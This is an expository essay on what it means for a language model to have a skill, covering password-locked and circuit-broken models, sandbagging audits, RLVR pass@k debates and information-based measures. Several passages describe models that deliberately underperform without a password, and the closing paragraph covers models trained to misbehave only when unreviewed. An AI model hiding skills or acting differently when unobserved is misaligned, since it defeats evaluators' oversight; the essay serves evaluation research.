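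A test can also miss a skill that the network certainly has. Reinforcement learning gives the network no good answers to imitate, so the network has to produce some itself before a reward can reinforce them. This recovered the skill when the locked network's default answers were occasionally correct. It failed when Greenblatt and colleagues trained a network to print random tokens whenever the password was absent, although the password still unlocked the skill.

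They also worried that a lock added at the end of training might be unusually easy to remove, so they trained small networks (18 million weights) from scratch with the lock present from the start. The task was a puzzle that required applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as many examples as unlocking networks that had learned the puzzle before the lock was added.

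The models tested in 2024 are now outdated, and later work tested harder locks and larger networks. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, introduced "circuit-broken" models in 2025. Training disrupts these models' internal activations on protected questions when the password is missing, and they resisted more methods for eliciting hidden skills than ordinary locked models did. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills but activation steering failed.

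About a year later, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) contradicted that conclusion about steering. It reports a form of steering that did as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, across eleven locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. A steering vector fitted on one dataset also worked on another. This matters because a vector of several thousand numbers could store the answers to a few hundred multiple-choice questions, but not the answers to questions that weren't used to fit it.

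Niyigaba and colleagues tested both kinds of hidden-skill model from *The Elicitation Game*. These are the accuracies of the versions built on a Mistral base model.

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved questions in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 58.4% |

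An evaluator who relied on five solved questions would find the skill in the password-locked model but probably miss it in the circuit-broken one. Relying on full fine-tuning would reverse these results. Results from fine-tuning the password-locked model also varied between runs, with a spread across five runs of 12 points for LoRA and 17 for full fine-tuning. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, success under one set of conditions is enough for a model to have the skill, so failure with any single method is weak evidence that the skill is absent.

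### Can the test for trying catch a locked model?

Locked models are a hard case for the behavioural test of trying, because their wrong answers can look like real attempts. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute with partners including Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two with hidden skills, and a blue team had to identify those two. One of the two, Cedar, had 70 billion weights but imitated an 8-billion-weight model unless its password was present.

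One question listed furniture and musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked how many instruments there were. With its password, Cedar answered 11, which is correct. Without it, Cedar left out the chairs but counted the trombones as one item and answered 8. This looks like a mistake by a weaker model that was trying to count. Such an answer could easily change when the list changed and stay the same when the question was reworded, so the test would count it as a genuine attempt that failed. Under the definition, the skill is still present, since Cedar succeeds with the password, but an evaluator who doesn't have the password can't apply the definition.

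The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly when it couldn't train them, and two when it could. Training was still the most effective method. Both locked models recovered their full performance after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task. Demonstrations of tasks on which a model wasn't underperforming did not work, in line with what Greenblatt and colleagues had found for tasks outside the lock.

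But the same training sometimes improved the three models that weren't hiding any ability. One of them got better at GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Taylor and colleagues count such gains as false positives, which is right if the aim is to catch deliberate hiding, but the gains may not be false positives if the aim is to find latent skill. One solved question can't teach much physics or chemistry, so training on it may have brought out knowledge that the model already had but was using badly.

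Two of these models also improved at noughts and crosses, but that result is more suspicious. The test was to win or draw against a perfect player. If that player always replies in the same way, a model could draw again by copying the moves of one drawn game. A single demonstration might therefore install the behaviour the test measures, so even limiting training to one example doesn't rule out a fink.

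### An image generator with a skill that prompts missed

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then tested whether the generators could draw a small blue circle, which was never in the training data. Nobody had hidden anything in these networks.

With ordinary prompts, some training runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 updates to the weights, and others never did. Park and colleagues tried two other methods on copies of the network saved during training. One added or subtracted the internal components that represent a concept, such as blue. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, specifying a stronger blue than the training pictures contained. Both methods worked in every run from about 6,000 updates onward.

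Adding the component for blue worked only on copies of the network from after about 6,000 updates, so the addition alone isn't enough to install the skill. Something in the network must have changed at around that point, although ordinary prompts didn't reveal the change for roughly another 2,000 updates. Experiments on locked models usually lack this comparison with a version of the same network from before it had the skill.

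Park and colleagues found a more extreme case with a dataset of celebrity photographs, in which they left pictures of women wearing hats out of the training data. Ordinary prompts never got the generator to draw a woman wearing a hat during 2 million updates, but internal interventions did from around update 500,000.

These experiments are much simpler than a language model writing code. The circles are 32 by 32 pixel images with two properties to combine, and the training data included both "small" and "blue". The method also requires a concept to correspond to a direction in the network's internal space that someone can find and push along. Still, the experiments show that a skill can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it.

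### What locked models leave open

Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways their models may differ from networks with naturally hidden skills. A locked model can follow one simple rule about a password, whereas a natural failure may depend on context in complicated ways. The locked skill is also unusually prominent because the developers had just trained the network to perform well on that task. A skill that pretraining left in a rarely used form could be much harder to bring out.

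Locked models always contain the skill, so testing elicitation methods on them can reveal when a method misses a skill but not when it teaches one. A method that taught every network the task from scratch would get a perfect score. To detect teaching, researchers need to give exactly the same treatment to networks that lack the skill. The function puzzle would suit this well, because one could train a small network without showing it half of the functions, then give it the same examples that unlock the others.

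It is much harder to know that a large language model lacks a skill. In the UK contest, for example, Taylor and colleagues allowed models that were not hiding skills to score at most five points below the models they came from. They explain that they would not need this rule if anyone could reliably verify that a model had really lost a skill.

Locked models are good evidence that a skill can clearly be "already present", because their developers measured the skill before hiding it, and a password with no information about the task brings it back. Most natural cases have no such record or password, and the network may have only part of the skill, as Untaught does.

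### The three networks

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, Locked can multiply. With the password in the prompt its answers are attempts at multiplication, and they are correct.

The untrained network can't multiply, provided the definition requires some minimum number of attempts, because every prompt produces only noise. Training it on 10 million examples produces a network that can multiply, but Harding and Sharadin count that as a different model. This blocks the triviality objection, because what a network could become no longer counts as something it can do.

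By this criterion, Untaught can multiply, which is harder to accept. Once a prompt defines the symbol, Untaught's answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so they count as successful attempts. Requiring the network to try rules out a prompt that lists all the products, since looking up an answer is a different task from working it out, but it doesn't rule out a prompt that states the rule. Greenblatt and colleagues allow only "reasonable" prompts, which don't themselves provide the capability. Their example of an unreasonable prompt is a French–English dictionary for a word-translation task, which doesn't settle whether a one-sentence definition also provides the capability.

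Suppose Locked's developers retrain it so that neither the password nor any other prompt gets it to multiply, although fine-tuning on ten examples still would. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which training has made a model incapable of attempting hate speech. They think we would want to say that the model has lost the ability, even though it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest a possible amendment, which also requires that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability of the relevant outputs, so someone would again have to decide how high that probability must be.

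By that standard, the retrained Locked can't multiply. But a footnote by Greenblatt and colleagues treats success after a small amount of fine-tuning as evidence that a model already had an ability, and Locked needs only ten examples. The standard and the footnote are consistent only if this evidence is misleading here, suggesting that some prompt would work when none does. The verdict is correct for someone who can only type prompts, and the paper says that its definition covers such users and not people who can fine-tune the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights could get Locked to multiply again by fine-tuning it on ten examples. A definition that covers these people has to allow some fine-tuning, with a limit between the ten examples Locked needs and the 10 million Untrained needs.

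## Is a skill present if a limited budget brings it out?

A budget-relative definition counts a skill as present if someone can bring it out using no more than a stated amount of sampling, data, computing or labour. The most developed version is Li and Liu's accessible support. They call training elicitation if it reweights behaviour already within practical reach, and creation if it brings new behaviour within reach.

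### How far reweighting can go

Consider again reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a prompt x, the trainer looks for the distribution q over responses y that maximises

E_q[R(x,y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of q · log(q/p₀) over all responses. It is zero when q equals the base model's distribution p₀ and grows as q differs more from p₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

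The probabilities in q must add up to one, so we add a term λ(Σq − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for such constraints. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each q(y|x) is zero:

R(x,y) − β[log(q(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Both β and λ are the same for every response, so log(q/p₀) equals R/β plus a constant, which gives the reweighting formula from earlier:

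q*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β).

The constant cancels when we compare two responses a and b:

log[q*(a)/q*(b)] = log[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β.

Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability 0.0001 and a popular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and that only the correct answer earns a reward, of 1. The wrong answer starts out 5,000 times as probable, so the correct answer overtakes it once 1/β exceeds the natural logarithm of 5,000, about 8.52, or equivalently once β falls below about 0.117. The correct answer's final probability is 1.5% at β = 0.2 and 69% at β = 0.1. A modest change in one setting can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a skill, even though the base model already gave the right answer about once in 10,000 tries.

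Real training may never reach the best possible outcome, which the formula describes, because the trainer can use only the answers the model happens to produce. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the trainer rewards each attempt according to how far it beats the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, none differs from the average, so the problem has no effect on the weights. With eight attempts and a success rate of 0.0001, all eight fail in about 1,249 groups out of 1,250.

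### Four regimes

Li and Liu divide post-training into four regimes according to how easily the base model reaches the target behaviour. In the easiest, which they call demonstration-covered elicitation, the model already shows the behaviour fairly reliably, the training data contain plenty of examples of it, and training makes it more consistent. Much training in format and style falls into this regime.

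In tail reweighting, the behaviour is rare but appears under repeated sampling, like the answer with a probability of 0.0001. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in these cases where ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't, and people easily mistake those gains for a new capability. Li and Liu think the fair comparison is with supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own successful samples.

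Barrier-crossing discovery concerns behaviour that depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long proofs or work with several tools. Li and Liu say that ordinary sampling can't reliably complete such a series, so developers have to change how the model generates its attempts, for example by searching over partial solutions or rewarding useful steps. But whether a behaviour lies behind a barrier or just in the tail depends on the budget. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It then produces a complete solution about once in 10 billion samples. Someone who can check each step and retry it until it is right needs only about 100 single-step attempts.

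The last regime is unsupported behaviour, to which the base model gives a probability of zero. Li and Liu place the sharp boundary between elicitation and creation here, but this is an idealisation because a softmax never gives exactly zero. In practice, zeros can come from how evaluators draw samples. With p set to 0.95, a common rule called top-p sampling considers only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 95%. If the right next token has a probability of 3% and more likely tokens account for 96%, the software will never choose it at this setting, however many samples it draws.

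So the working boundary depends on the budget and the settings. Li and Liu accept this and call accessible support a diagnostic concept with no single way to estimate it.

### The effect of a sampling budget

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each sample has probability p = 0.001 of being correct, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@100 is 9.5%, pass@1,000 is about 63% and pass@5,000 is over 99%. An evaluator who counts an ability as present when the chance of success is above 50% would report it absent with a budget of 100 samples and present with a budget of 1,000, even though the network and the problem are the same.

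Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) searched 53,682 competition-style mathematics problems for ones that small open models failed in 1,024 attempts. They found 41 that none of their eleven base models solved. If a trained model then solves one of these problems, they count that as an expansion of what its base model could do. Yet a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem fails 1,024 times in a row 36% of the time, and it would probably solve the problem if given another 1,024 attempts. With 95% confidence, 1,024 straight failures show only that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

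### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

The largest body of evidence on sampling budgets comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They also tested programming and visual reasoning. They drew up to 128, 256 or 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the benchmark.

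The trained models did far better on one attempt, but the base models caught up as k grew and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern became stronger with more training. These are the scores of a 7-billion-weight model on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
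|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems that year, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. They conclude that the training made existing solutions easier to sample and added no new reasoning. But a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, beat its base at every k. The test can therefore also give evidence that training created a skill.

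Their conclusion is a little stronger than their results support. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, models trained with each of six algorithms scored slightly above the base model at k = 256. They compared the probabilities of whole reasoning paths on only two problems. They also leave open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with much more reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, tried roughly that. According to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), its developers argued that the ceiling appears only in specialised domains where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere. An NVIDIA report on the same model, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes how the developers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights,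 for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

The developers also occasionally replaced the p₀ in the penalty with the current model. In the idealised formula, two rounds of training with one such reset between them multiply p₀ by exp(R/β) twice, which has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, the first round would raise the correct answer from 0.01% to 1.5%, and the second would raise it to 69%. The model moves further from the original with each round, even though it stays fairly close to where that round started.

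Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, retested the ProRL models with much larger budgets, up to 16,384 samples per question on some puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model got 96% right in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three puzzle tasks, the first version of ProRL still beat the base model at the largest budget tested. Across 3,404 questions in all subjects, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model solved. These results give some support to the claim that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve outside mathematics, since 39 of the 48 gains were outside mathematics, but losses overall were more than three times as common as gains.

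Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. If a question has a success rate of 0.001, then across two runs of 1,024 samples from the same network, it will appear newly solved 23% of the time and newly lost just as often. Because chance produces gains and losses equally often, it can't explain why losses were so much more common.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. It treats the model as choosing among solution strategies that it shares across problems, and proves that once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. Suppose, for example, that 90 problems can be solved only with algebra and 10 only by drawing a diagram, and the base model tries each method half the time. It scores 50% with one attempt and almost 100% with 256. If training makes it choose algebra 99.99% of the time, it will score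 90% with one attempt but still only about 90% with 256, because it almost never draws a diagram.

### The replies of 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training produces real gains on some problems despite a net loss. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem. A problem with even one success in eight probably has a pass@256 close to 100% already, so further training on it can only narrow the model's range of answers without extending what the model solves in 256 attempts. Averaged over two benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

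They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times, and a fair number became solvable early in training. Such comparisons need care, because problems selected for extreme results are likely to give less extreme ones later. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with eight problems, chosen because a variant called RL-REPLACE had solved them within 16 attempts and two other models hadn't. RL-REPLACE's accuracy on these problems was 9.4%, but it fell to 3.6% with 256 samples.

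Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence from an experiment that updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This lifted pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Unlike GRPO, their method penalises an attempt even when the whole group fails, so the model learned from wrong answers to these problems without ever being shown a correct one. Lowering the probability of wrong answers can still help. If the model learns to avoid answers that took up 90% of the probability, and every other answer becomes more likely by the same factor, a correct answer's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, and its pass@256 from 2.5% to 23%. With a budget of 256 samples, many such problems would move into the accessible support. Li and Liu's definition would count that as creation, although the only feedback was which of the model's own answers were wrong.

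A refined version of the method solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME within 256 samples, while the base model solved 16. On three larger benchmarks, it scored within half a point of the base model. The method therefore avoided the usual losses, but the evidence that it expanded what the model could solve is weak and comes from a single training set and models of about 7 billion weights.

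Cai and colleagues got a bigger effect by adding information from outside the model. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model 256 times per problem and chose ten problems it could barely solve and ten just out of reach. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to those twenty and applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise concludes that expanding what a model can solve requires something beyond ordinary RLVR, such as distillation, search or tools.

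These experiments make it likely that ordinary RLVR mostly makes a model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. There are exceptions, especially on puzzles, and changing the training problems can produce more of them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, so even training that only makes each step more reliable can bring whole solutions within reach. With 50 steps, raising the reliability of each from 80% to 95% increases the overall success rate from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13.

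### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random is right one time in 1,000, so its expected pass@1,024 is 64% and its expected pass@8,192 is over 99.9%. On the 2024 AIME, Wu and colleagues report a pass@8,192 of 93.3% for the base model and 83.3% for the first version of ProRL, so random guessing would probably have scored higher than either model.

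Guessing can still favour the base model in such comparisons, even though the models were not choosing at random. A model whose guesses are scattered over hundreds of numbers will occasionally hit the right one, while a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer never will. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models give fewer distinct final answers. The base model's lead at large k could therefore come partly from its more varied errors.

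*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tests whether correct answers come from sound reasoning by counting a success only if a second language model also approves the reasoning. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version. The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its ordinary pass@k, while the trained model's reasoning was consistently sound.

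Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model's rare successes were lucky guesses. They read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in the school mathematics set GSM8K, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for five out of six. Programming is better evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up there too.

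But "valid" is a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues print base-model solutions as correct, including one to an AIME question about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The solution's last attempt uses the right method but adds the ownership totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so although the model knew the method, it reached the correct answer, 73, by luck.

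*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's answers are correct. At τ = 0.1, the random number generator scores zero, but so does a model that properly solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, the kind of ability that large sampling budgets are supposed to reveal. For rare abilities, it is safer to keep pass@k, use tasks whose answers can't be guessed, and report how well guessing would do.

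### Is the threshold arbitrary?

The studies in this section count a skill as accessible after 256, 1,024 or 16,384 samples, but nothing about neural networks makes one of these numbers the right one. A critic can object that if the answer changes with the budget, the definition describes the evaluator's choices rather than the network.

Whether a limited budget brings out a skill depends on both the model and the budget, and many other properties also depend on conditions. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 70 °C on top of Everest, so a statement about its boiling point is incomplete without the pressure. With the pressure specified, the statement is true or false because of how water behaves. Likewise, "This model solves the problem within 1,000 samples at least half the time" specifies the budget and is true or false because of how the model behaves. Wu and colleagues explicitly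 define accessibility this way, as a success rate above a stated level ε.

This reply is harder to defend when the budget reverses a ranking. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL got 28% right in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. Nobody can say which model has more of this ability without naming a budget. The two results don't contradict each other, and a graph of pass@k for every k shows both. But an evaluator must choose the budget before seeing the graph, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the result they want.

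A claim that a model has a skill is checkable if another evaluator could repeat the test and get a different result. The claim therefore has to specify the exact model, problems, prompt, sampling settings, budget, scoring method and the success rate that counts as having the skill. For example, Chen and colleagues' experiments support the claim that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 78.5% of the problems in OlympiadBench within 256 samples of at most 4,096 tokens each, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, if a response counts as correct whenever any of its boxed answers matches the key. This scoring rule matters because a response with several boxed answers has several chances to match.

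The claim should also say who picks out the successes. Pass@k assumes a checker that makes no mistakes and takes no effort to use. Someone with the answer key or a set of tests can find the one good sample in a thousand, but that sample is of little use to someone who can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

### Budgets in different currencies

A budget stated only as a number of samples leaves out other resources, such as training examples and prompt length. The locked network in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, which printed random tokens, would need an astronomical number of samples to produce good answers by chance, although its password brought them out at once. For a mathematics problem with a success rate of 0.01, a few hundred samples are enough to find a solution, but making the model solve such problems reliably may take thousands of training examples. The mathematics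 is far more accessible than the locked skill when measured by samples, but the order may well reverse when measured by the length of the prompt that brings out a good answer.

Finding a method can take much more labour than using it. An evaluator might search for years for a password that takes a second to type. Anyone who sets a budget should therefore state whether it includes the search.

One could convert every resource into money, but then a skill could become present in an unchanged network because computing got cheaper. Sampling also doesn't always take fewer GPU hours than training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used over 20,000 GPU hours to build and analyse their benchmark, while *Scaling Up RL* reports 16,000 for training NVIDIA's model, although on a newer type of chip. It is better to state a limit for each resource and accept that some pairs of skills can't be ranked overall.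 One skill is more accessible than another, however the resources are weighted, if it needs less of at least one resource and no more of any other.

### The three networks

The three invented networks show how much the choice of resource matters. In the table, Locked is the version that no prompt can unlock, and multiplication counts as present if the network reaches 95% accuracy.

| Budget | Locked | Untaught | Untrained |
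|---|---|---|---|
| a one-sentence prompt, small problems only | absent | present | absent |
| 100 training examples | present | absent | absent |
| 100,000 training examples | present | present | absent |
| 100 million training examples | present | present | present |

Every entry is a definite fact about a network, even though Locked and Untaught rank in opposite orders in the first two rows. The triviality objection holds only in the last row, where the budget is so large that it excludes nothing.

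Repeated sampling can make Untrained appear to have the skill. If the answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 and the network picks tokens more or less at random, it has an 86% chance of printing the right product at least once in 100,000 tries. An evaluator with an answer key could then pick out the correct answer, even though the network has never processed a number. Requiring a success rate clearly above chance rules out this case.

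Limiting the number of examples doesn't distinguish examples that bring out a skill from examples that teach it, and adding a chance baseline won't fix this. With a limit of 100,000 examples, Untaught counts as having multiplication, but the examples may have taught it. Lowering the limit to ten doesn't completely solve the problem, because ten examples that show Locked what the symbol ⊛ means count the same as ten that contain the answers to a ten-question test.

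## Is a skill present if a short addition to the network is enough?

A computer stores training examples, prompts and adapter weights as bits, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all three on one scale. They measure how much information a network contains about a task by how much the network shortens the program needed to do that task.

### Two lengths and their difference

A task T, in this scheme, consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that grades each output. In school mathematics, the inputs are problems in words, and S gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program P is its average grade on inputs x drawn from p:

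score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))].

The task complexity C(Tδ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(Tδ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The conditional complexity C(Tδ|θ) has the same definition, except that the program may also read a model's weights, θ, which don't count towards its length. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

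I(Tδ; θ) = C(Tδ) − C(Tδ|θ).

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Task complexity extends this idea to a whole range of inputs and allows for imperfect answers.

A phone number shows why the difference matters more than the conditional length. Suppose the task is to give a stranger's ten-digit number, which appears nowhere in a model's training data. Ten digits take about 33 bits, so a very short program can add the number to the model. In the experiments below, the shortest program that gets a strong model to do school mathematics well is over 4,000 bits long. Judged by conditional length alone, the phone number was closer to being in the model than the mathematics was. But a program without the model also needs only the 33 bits and a line of code, so using the model doesn't shorten the program, and I is about zero. A program that solved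 word problems without a model would presumably be enormous, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic, so using the model removes nearly all of its length.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove two simple limits. A program can always ignore the model, so C(Tδ|θ) is never larger than C(Tδ), and I is never negative. A program can also carry the model inside it. If K(θ) is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights, then

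C(Tδ) ≤ K(θ) + C(Tδ|θ) + a constant,

and therefore I can't exceed K(θ) by more than that constant.

The second limit answers the triviality objection by showing why a random network such as Untrained contains almost no information about any task. A computer normally generates a new network's random weights from a short number called a seed. The seed and a few lines of code are enough to print all the weights, so K(θ) is tiny.

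### Turning examples, adapters and prompts into programs

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build them in three ways and measure the results.

Some of their programs contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them when run. Arithmetic coding compresses the examples using the model's own predictions. A token the model gives probability q takes about −log₂ q bits (1 bit at 50%, 10 bits at 0.1%), so examples the model predicts well take up little space. Other programs contain an already trained adapter, stored at 16 bits per number, or fewer in a version of LoRA that also learns how precisely to store each matrix. The rest leave the weights unchanged and contain a compressed prompt with solved examples and sometimes a description of the task.

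The length of a program is the size of its Python script plus the size of the file holding its examples, adapter or prompt. It doesn't include Python libraries or the work of finding the program, so an adapter trained on 395,000 mathematics problems adds only its own size.

The experiments used three open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion), all taken from the end of the main stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so at least about half of this program is code for running the model. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

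Further improvement took far more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs hardly improved on that. Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, compressed examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

The comparison with random networks is the strongest part of the evidence. The best score any program got from a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained one. Only the starting weights differed, so the gap must come from pretraining. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The random network's score is higher there probably because even meaningless text can obey some of the rules.

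SmolLM3 is a less clear case. Its GSM8K score levelled off, at 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up nearly the same space, so the program almost certainly stores a complete new set of weights and doesn't need the base model when it runs. Pretraining surely helped later training find those weights, but program length doesn't measure that help.

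Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested versions of the models after their developers' post-training, which covers instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. SmolLM3's best score rose to 82.8%. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved these versions' scores, whereas the pretrained Olmo3-7B had needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. They interpret this to mean that post-training makes a skill from pretraining reachable with a much shorter program. However, they note that both developers had included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which could partly explain the effect. The post-trained weights may already contain what a longer program would otherwise have had to add.

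### Thirteen numbers

Other experiments limit how many of the network's parameters, or weights, training may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and colleagues trained only a random selection of parameters. Training between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fitted this relationship across several tasks and model families.

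Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with mathematics. Even at its smallest setting, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million numbers on a model with 8 billion weights, because every matrix gets its own B and A. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the directions in which each matrix W already acts most strongly, mixes them with fixed random matrices P₁, P₂ and so on, and trains only the amounts v₁, v₂ and so on of each mixture to add:

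W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ.

Here U, S and V come from a standard decomposition of W and stay fixed. Many matrices can share the same amounts, so the total can be as low as one number. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K:

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does better here because a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit of information, all of it relevant. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also trains the network to reproduce many details of wording that have nothing to do with correctness.

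The adapter's thirteen numbers, at 16 bits each, take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The test set has 1,319 problems, so a gain of 15 points means about 200 more correct answers. A whole number below 1,000 takes about 10 bits to store, so the adapter could hold only about 20 of those answers. It is also very hard to see how 26 bytes could teach a model to solve word problems. Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer solutions.

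That seems likely, but the headline gain may be overstated. Elsewhere in the same paper, the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, a figure from another team's evaluation, and 91.8% after 13 parameters are trained. The starting score evidently depends a lot on the test set-up, and much of the 15-point gain could be due to format. Gains were larger on harder problems. On AMC23, a set of competition questions, the score rose from 30.0% to 54.5%. The model had already been instruction-tuned, and the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. Llama models barely improved when fewer than five parameters were trainable.

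Fine-tuning only a small share of a model's parameters can also help to find tendencies that the model rarely shows. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One, for instance, ignored dangers that users mentioned. Ten prompt-based attacks couldn't distinguish these models from five well-behaved controls. Fine-tuning a random 5% of the parameters on examples of the bad behaviour did distinguish them, because the misbehaving models learned it faster. The method failed when too few parameters were trained, because neither group learned the behaviour, and when too many were trained, because both groups did.

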